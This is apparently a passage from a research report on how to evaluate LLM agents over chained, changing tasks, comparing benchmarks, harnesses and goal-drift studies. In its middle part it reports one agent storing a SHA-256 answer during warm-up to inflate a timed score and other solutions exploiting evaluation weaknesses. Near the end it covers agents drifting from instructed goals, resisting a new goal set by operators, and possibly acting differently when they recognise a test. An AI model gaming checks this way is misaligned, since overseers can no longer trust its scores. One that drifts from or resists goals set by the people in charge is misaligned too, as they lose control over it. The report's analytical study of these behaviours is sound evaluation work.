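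The plateau is also not an upper limit on what the agents could do. EdgeBench points out that longer runs may open up routes that were out of reach before, which would raise the plateau. The curve is an average over many tasks, and single runs have long flat stretches and sudden jumps. A plateau of 55 therefore doesn't mean that any run will settle at 55, and it doesn't correspond to a final state that a tester could inspect. Each EdgeBench task is also one continuous problem, so a curve fitted before a rule change gives no reason to expect the same plateau after it.

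### Economies with no natural end

*EcoGym* (2026), a benchmark by the company OPPO, gives agents three simulated businesses to run, with no target that ends the task. In Vending, the agent buys and sells goods. In Freelance, it takes on paid tasks while managing its energy and stress. In Operation, it runs an online platform and tries to keep the average number of daily users high. The simulation stops after 365 days, or sooner if the business fails. The table shows averages for five of the models, with the spread between runs.

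| Model | Vending: net worth | Freelance: income | Operation: daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 11,272 ± 1,037 | 2,697 ± 230 | 1,396 ± 54 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 5,676 ± 634 | 1,816 ± 569 | 1,194 ± 55 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2,125 ± 411 | 286 ± 494 | 1,210 ± 219 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 1,844 ± 329 | 242 ± 374 | 1,595 ± 71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,062 ± 270 | 1,434 ± 166 | 1,096 ± 65 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in Operation, ahead of the three human experts' average of 1,404, and worst of these five in Freelance. Its spread in Freelance is larger than its average, and with only three runs per model, the average is a poor guide to a typical run.

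The usual stopping rule would not help in Operation, because the platform gradually loses users if the agent does nothing. The user count is most likely to stop changing once the platform is dead, and a good agent has to keep acting to maintain the count. In Vending, Gemini-3-Pro explored products and set prices early on, then settled into a regular cycle of reordering stock, but its net worth was still changing.

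In such tasks, a tester can look for a steady rate instead of a steady state. Suppose the depot stayed open after stage 3, one unit arrived each day, and an agent alternated between the two routes, earning 5, 4, 5, 4 and so on. Its total would keep rising and its daily earnings would keep changing, but its average over any two consecutive days would be 4.5. The tester has to choose an averaging period at least as long as the cycle, which in a business may be a whole season.

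If no rate settles either, the result is best described as a score at day 365. That score is usable, but the choice of day can matter a great deal, as the changing rankings in FM-Bench showed. Reporting scores at several dates would show whether the ranking depends on the cut-off.

When the last day is fixed, the final result also depends on how the benchmark values unfinished business. EcoGym's net worth includes goods in stock at their wholesale cost and orders that the agent has paid for but not received, so an agent that restocked on day 364 is no worse off than one that kept the cash. The drawback is that goods nobody wants also count at full cost. In the depot, leftover units are worth nothing, which is simpler but makes sense only because the agent knows when the depot will close.

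### Similar results from different processes

Agents can also finish with nearly the same score after working in very different ways. Li and colleagues ran seven models on their 36 tasks, three times each, and calculated three measures of how each run went. *Solution framing* is higher when the agent finds a good solution early. *Execution* is the share of versions that worked, with a deduction for failed builds. *Feedback control* combines how much of its best score the agent kept with how well it recovered from setbacks.

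| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Share of its best score reached by the first version | 45.3% | 83.7% |
| Scored versions per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Recovery from setbacks (1 is full and immediate) | 0.61 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 started low and improved over many versions, while Gemini-3.1-Pro started close to its best and soon stopped. Developers might work on GPT-5.5's first ideas, but for Gemini they might look at its failed builds or its tendency to stop early.

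The process measures need as much care as the final score. Gemini has the higher score for feedback control but recovered less well when a change made things worse. It made few changes and so had few setbacks, and a run with no setbacks is scored only on keeping its best result. Li and colleagues acknowledge this.

Their way of handling different stopping times has a similar effect. To calculate solution framing, they compare all runs over 20 versions and extend shorter runs by repeating their best score. An agent that scores 0.6 on its first attempt and quits therefore gets the same 0.6 as one that makes nineteen more attempts without improving. This makes runs of different lengths comparable, but it assumes that the agent that quit would not have improved. Later results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that this assumption is often wrong.

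A high final score can also come from a solution that doesn't do the job. Li and colleagues examined the best of three solutions for each model and task, and classified 16 of these 252 solutions as exploiting a weakness in the evaluation. In a separate experiment on reusing lessons from earlier tasks, Gemini-3.1-Pro had to speed up the calculation of a standard code called a SHA-256 digest. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, which raised its score without making the calculation any faster. A log can reveal this kind of problem, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that reporting only whether agents passed or failed makes an evaluation less credible.

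### Ending with a common probe

A *common probe* is a short extra task that every agent receives after its run ends. If the probe tests the finished product, it can use fresh inputs, so a program that returns a stored answer will fail. *NetAgentBench* (2026), a test of network configuration, uses a related check and counts a solution as robust only if the required properties hold in a second state as well as in the final one.

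A probe can also test the agent. In the depot, the tester could give every agent two extra units after stage 3 and a notice saying that the prices have swapped again and which route now earns 5 points per unit. An agent that follows the notice earns 10 points. The old-route agent earns 8 if it repeats its earlier mistake. The probe reveals this habit even though the agent looked perfect in stage 3 from both starting points.

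A probe at the end of ordinary runs doesn't show why an agent fails, because the agents reach it with different histories. In Ye's set-shifting test, by contrast, copies of one run reach the same working tools by different routes, so evaluators can check whether the route matters. An end-of-run probe should use a copy of the final state so that it can't change the result, and the agents shouldn't know its content in advance.

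### A reporting protocol

A designer could put these remedies together as follows.

1. Before the first run, write down what the score counts, which properties the final state must have and which must hold throughout. Have someone try to satisfy the list with a bad solution.
2. Choose the tolerance, *m* and the hard limit from pilot runs that continue to the limit. State whether the harness accepts an agent's decision to stop.
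3. Save the environment and the agent's notes at the start of the last stage, and run the final check on that saved state.
4. Run the last stage from the agent's own state and from at least one common snapshot, with the same hidden set of random draws for every agent.
5. Record how each run ended: it settled, the agent handed in its work, the agent failed beyond recovery (by going bankrupt, for example), it reached the limit, or a technical fault interrupted it. Publish the number of runs in each group and their scores.
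6. Report the last score and the best score, with the steps, working time and money used. If agents stopped at different times, add their scores at several common times.
7. Give the raw score next to the rescaled one, and say where the floor and the ceiling came from.
8. Run the common probe in a copy of the final state and report its result separately.

For a small test, the own-state runs, one snapshot and a record of how each run ended would be a good start. This adds only one run of the last stage per chain, and in the depot it is enough to tell the greedy agent from the forgetful one.

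## Whether a result holds for other harnesses and other tasks

Even a fair comparison of final states describes particular models in one harness, with one prompt, on one set of chains. People usually quote the result as a fact about the models. That is reasonable only if the models still rank in the same order when a tester changes the harness, prompt and chains, and often they don't.

### The same model in different harnesses

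In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 32 scenarios from the everyday work of AI researchers and software developers. Each scenario has up to five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the results of earlier tasks affect later ones. In one scenario, the agent writes a board game and then keeps adding features to it. They ran six models on ten of the scenarios in three harnesses: their own, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's kits for building agents. The table gives the average percentage score on the grading criteria.

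| Model | AgencyBench's harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Minimax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude-4.5-Opus leads GPT-5.2 by 18 points in Anthropic's harness and trails it by 12 in OpenAI's. Both models average about 56 across all three harnesses. Li, Shi and colleagues conclude that commercial models do best in their own developers' harnesses, but most of their evidence is Claude's 20.5-point gain in Anthropic's. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's harness, which could easily be chance with ten scenarios. Minimax-M2 and GLM-4.6, which have no connection with Anthropic, also did best in Anthropic's harness.

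The choice of tasks mattered about as much for some models. In AgencyBench's own harness, Kimi-K2-Thinking beat GLM-4.6 by 17 points on these ten scenarios but trailed it by 4 on all 32. GPT-5.2, Claude-4.5-Opus and Gemini-3-Pro scored about the same on both sets, so how closely scores on a subset match scores on the full set can depend on the model.

The harness had an even larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports the model's results in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations, and the model's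 best score there was 99.9%.

The measured benefit of reasoning also depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but only from 98.0% to 98.6% in the provider's own. ARC Prize now reports results from both, which seems right because the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the provider's shows what a customer could get from the model.

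In a chain of stages, harnesses differ in the state they carry from one stage to the next, so a poor result in the standard harness may come from poor notes. Prompts can matter as much as harnesses, as Ye's adaptive prompt showed. But a different harness doesn't always help so much. In HandsOffBench, it raised the best share of completed subtasks by only seven percentage points.

To find out whether a harness helps an agent adapt to a rule change, a tester needs to run the no-change control in both harnesses. Suppose one harness gives 80% success without a rule change and 50% with it, and another gives 90% and 60%. The second harness is better overall, but the rule change lowers success by 30 points in both. If the second harness gave 90% and 80% instead, the drop would be only 10 points, so it would be helping the agent adapt.

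### When the surface changes but the rule stays

In card sorting, the rule changes while the cards look the same. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) does the reverse in ten of its 20 text games, keeping the hidden rule but changing the characters, objects or layout between episodes. Li, Qiu and colleagues wrote the rules so that ordinary knowledge wouldn't help. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work achieves nothing.

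In the main experiment, agents played each game five or ten times, with three independent trials. The choice of harness again made a large difference to scores. Claude Opus 5 averaged 53.8 (on a scale from 0 to 100) in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and 62.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.6-SOL's average peak score rose from 57.0 in OpenCode, where it ranked eighth of the eleven models tested, to 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex, which would have ranked fourth among the OpenCode results.

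To measure the effect of surface changes, Li, Qiu and colleagues also ran each changing game with nothing changed between episodes. The *learning slope* is the number of points an agent gains per episode, estimated from a line fitted to ten episodes.

| Agent | Slope, same game every time | Slope, surface changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 | −2.67 |
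| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 | −2.15 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 | −1.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 | −1.73 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 | −0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 | −0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 | +0.19 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 | +0.41 |

Seven of the nine agents learned more slowly when the surface changed. Judging from the logs, this may be because some agents remembered what had worked but not why, and kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. In a game that never changes, this habit earns points and looks like learning. In the promotion game, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested preferences again with each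 new boss.

GPT-5.6-SOL's slope fell by about half in OpenCode and rose slightly in Codex, so even the effect of a surface change can depend on the harness. Small differences in this table are weak evidence because there were so few trials. An agent that starts out playing well can also have a low slope, because it has less room to improve.

A chain could include both surface changes and rule changes. An agent that has learned the rule should keep using it when only the surface changes and drop it when the rule changes. An agent that has memorised a menu position will probably fail both times. Without the surface-only stage, a tester might blame the rule change for a failure that any new menu would have caused.

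The best way to store experience also depended on the model. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared six methods, five of which carry something from one episode to the next. With Kimi K3, keeping the full history led or tied for the lead on all four measures. With Claude Opus 5, it led on none, and EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's prompt after each episode, had the highest peak and average scores. But EvoTest could generalise too quickly. After one failed attempt to combine ingredients into a gem, it added a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. The kind of task also matters. In EvoLink-Bench, old material helped more with rules the user had explained than with practised skills.

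College students played the same games, with 21 to 30 participants per game. The best person in each game had an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 81.8 for the best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. This is weak evidence that people are better at such games, because the human figure uses only the highest scorer in each game, while the agents' figures are averages over their trials. The average for the top five people was 75.1, which several agents beat.

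People varied their actions more from one episode to the next than agents did, with an average similarity of 0.54 in the fixed games, compared with 0.66 for agents. After a worse episode, people reached a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, and agents 22%. The human figures cover only the top three people in each game, whom the researchers chose for their high peaks, so the selection probably explains some of the second difference. The strongest people did better in some games that required a new strategy, and agents did better in some that required long sequences of actions or exact calculation.

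### A board game that agents learned to practise

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests learning with a longer game. In EBR-bench, an agent repeatedly plays the first five in-game days of *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent gets the rulebook and can take notes, and its score is the number of objectives it achieves out of 21. Only the last few playthroughs count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment.

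At the launch in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives.

Poor tactics were one reason the agents trailed the expert. Enemies and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, compared with 2.1 each for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. The agents also tried few kinds of deck, although a strong deck can be worth twice as many points as a weak one. Giving them an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so better notes alone would not have closed the gap, though a more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

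Newer models improve with practice. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, describes a *learning score* that compares runs of ten playthroughs with separate runs of two. In July 2026, these scores were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The July launch scores therefore reflected the models of that summer rather than a lasting limit of LLM agents.

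The comparison with people is approximate. A person can't start again as a beginner, so Epoch AI estimates human learning by subtracting each person's result in the first two playthroughs from their result in the scored ones. This may overstate human learning, because players had less reason to pursue objectives in playthroughs that didn't count.

The harness summarises the conversation when it reaches a set length, and this setting could matter about as much as practice. Lowering the limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and reduced Claude Fable 5's by 11.9, or between two and three objectives each. But when Epoch AI informally tried Claude Code and Codex around the launch, neither improved performance significantly, so the gains from these harnesses in Learn2Play Bench may not extend to other games.

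An outside audit suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, because the notes often contained contradictions. Epoch AI declined because it counts keeping good notes as part of the ability being tested. Someone who wants to know how well an agent could learn with good support might reasonably disagree.

The results can also depend on a single detail of the game. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it found a card that let it bypass much of the fatigue and travel, though several other models scored about the same with and without the card. Epoch AI has since banned it. The two versions of the game would make a good chain, in which an agent learns to rely on the card, loses it halfway through, and then plays on alongside a control that never had it. If the first agent did worse than the control, its earlier success would have left it with a habit or gaps in its knowledge of the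 rest of the game.

### Clean and disturbed conditions

Experiments often keep the environment fixed, but real conditions change. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents under changing conditions in a small grid game. The agent sees only nearby squares and has to collect three keys and leave through a door. Some squares may look like something else, and hazards spread. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another square every 50, and its actions become less reliable or are penalized more heavily every 100. The table shows the percentage of 50 maps that each model won with all these disturbances active.

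| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that ordinary and robust performance differ widely and that rankings are unstable. Both claims are plausible, but this evidence for them is weak. Each win rate is based on 50 maps, so its margin of error is up to 14 points either way, and Gemini 3 Pro leads on the smallest grid by only one map. The main results also lack undisturbed runs for comparison. A separate set of tests applies one disturbance at a time, but it has only five games per setting, so a single game changes the win rate by 20 points. Some of its odder results, such as GPT-5.2 winning almost every game when it jumped every ten steps, may not recur if the tests are repeated.

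Another problem is that a quick agent could win before the changes it was supposed to adapt to. Excluding Qwen3-235B, which won only one game, winning runs on the smallest grid averaged 23 to 43 steps, so a typical win came before the first jump. Even on the largest grid, they averaged 42 to 85 steps, and the agent's own abilities did not change until step 100.

Singh and colleagues provide better evidence that rankings can change, because two models swapped places between the original and changed versions of their tasks. The grid game could provide the same kind of evidence if each model played the same 50 maps with and without the disturbances.

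### Dropping a rule but keeping the goal

An agent that readily changes its behaviour may do well on tests of adaptation but still be unsafe if it changes its goal just as readily. Arike, Donoway and colleagues call this change of goal *goal drift* in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). Their agent manages an investment fund and is instructed to pursue a main goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The available stocks are either profitable with high emissions or unprofitable with low emissions, so pursuing profit conflicts with reducing emissions.

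In the *pressure* test, the agent receives news and emails for 30 simulated quarters that favour the competing goal but contain no instruction to change its own goal. In the *goal-switching* test, the agent first pursues a temporary goal, such as making profits until the fund reaches a certain size. It then has to notice that this phase is over and spend ten quarters on its main goal. A combined test adds pressure to this second phase.

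The agent can drift by buying the wrong stocks or by failing to sell those it bought for the temporary goal. Arike and colleagues compare each test run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no temporary goal:

- **drift through action** = φ_baseline − φ_test, where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that suit its main goal;
- **drift through inaction** = ψ_test − ψ_baseline, where ψ is the share of the final portfolio in stocks that suit the temporary goal.

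If an agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift through action is 0.2. Negative values count as zero.

All four models tested drifted to some extent, though the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Longer temporary phases made drift worse. With a plain instruction to maximise profits, scores for drift through action under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A high score doesn't always mean that the agent lost track of its goal, because a fund manager given that instruction might reasonably respond to investors' complaints about pollution. Some tests used a stronger prompt, which told the agent that profit was its only goal.

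In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models and a more explicit version of the strong prompt. They also had the models take over runs in which GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had drifted.

| Test in the trading simulation | Correct response | Result for the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Keep the goal | Almost no drift |
| Taking over a drifted run under pressure | Return to the goal | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently |
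| End of a 32-step temporary goal | Return to the main goal | Most drifted little; Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse |
| Taking over after a 32-step temporary goal | Return to the main goal | Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps |
| New goal written into the system prompt | Adopt the new goal | Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept the old one |

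GPT-4o-mini still drifted in the ordinary pressure test when given the more explicit prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the newer models' success on that test. But the takeover result under pressure comes from a single inherited run, and other histories might have had a different effect.

In many of the failures after taking over from a temporary goal, the agents put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, although their instructions told them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift. In this report's terms, it is closer to incomplete adaptation, because the agents had identified the right goal but didn't correct the carried state. Repeating the goal would probably help less than telling them to check what they already held.

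When the person in charge changes the goal, as in the last test in the table, the agent should adopt the new one. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that strongly resist drift may also resist this kind of correction. Obedience to the system prompt was a poor predictor of drift. Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt over a contradictory user message, but it drifted in several of the other tests.

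The takeover results also changed in a hospital simulation, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. After taking over a drifted run under pressure, most models recovered, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The hospital task is simpler than trading, which may explain the difference. The task also raises an ethical problem, since a model that puts the sickest patients first may be rejecting the goal rather than forgetting it.

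A chain can test both abilities by varying the rules and the pressure separately. In stage 2 of the depot, the tester could change the prices or keep them the same, and could add an email from local shopkeepers asking for more deliveries by the less profitable route. The agent's goal is still to earn points.

| Stage 2 | Best route | Agent that never changes | Agent that yields to the email |
|---|---|---|---|
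| Prices stay, no email | North | North | North |
| Prices swap, no email | South | North | South |
| Prices stay, email asks for South | North | North | South |
| Prices swap, email asks for North | South | North | North |

An agent that never changes looks perfectly loyal if the tester runs only the third version, and an agent that yields to the email looks perfectly adaptable if the tester runs only the second. In the fourth version, both agents ship by North for different reasons, so the tester needs the other versions to tell them apart.

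### Simple chains and realistic ones

Keeping the chain simple makes it easier to find out why agents fail. When an agent fails ten hours into a software project, the cause could be a lost note, an old mistake in the code, a vague request or a task that was too hard. In the depot, the tester can see from the log which of the three abilities failed. The tester also knows the best possible score, can copy a run at the moment of the change, and can repeat the test hundreds of times. Failures in simple tasks are hard to explain away, as when Qwen3-8B moved files that its own history showed as locked.

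There are reasons to use realistic chains besides their resemblance to paid work. An experiment that holds everything else fixed measures an effect only under those conditions, and the results above suggest that the conditions matter a great deal. Changing the harness reversed the order of two leading models, and most of the inherited drift disappeared when the task moved from trading to a hospital. If such interactions are common, the causes a tester finds in a toy task may not be the ones that matter in an office. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Menon and colleagues found signs of this in some of their transcripts. Simple tests can also become too easy. GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly all of ARC Prize's games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

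Realistic chains are better than simple ones for deciding whether to use an agent, because no simple chain has yet been shown to predict workplace performance. They are much less useful for deciding what to fix, because every realistic detail adds another possible cause of failure. Some designs partly avoid this trade-off by making one controlled change in a realistic setting, as Froger and colleagues did with persistent sessions.

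A tester can also combine realistic and small chains. After a failure in a realistic chain, the tester can look for the smallest chain that still produces it, where it is practical to run many repeats and easy to compare possible remedies. The tester then tries the best remedy in the original chain, preferably in more than one harness. If it doesn't help there, the small chain has left out something important.
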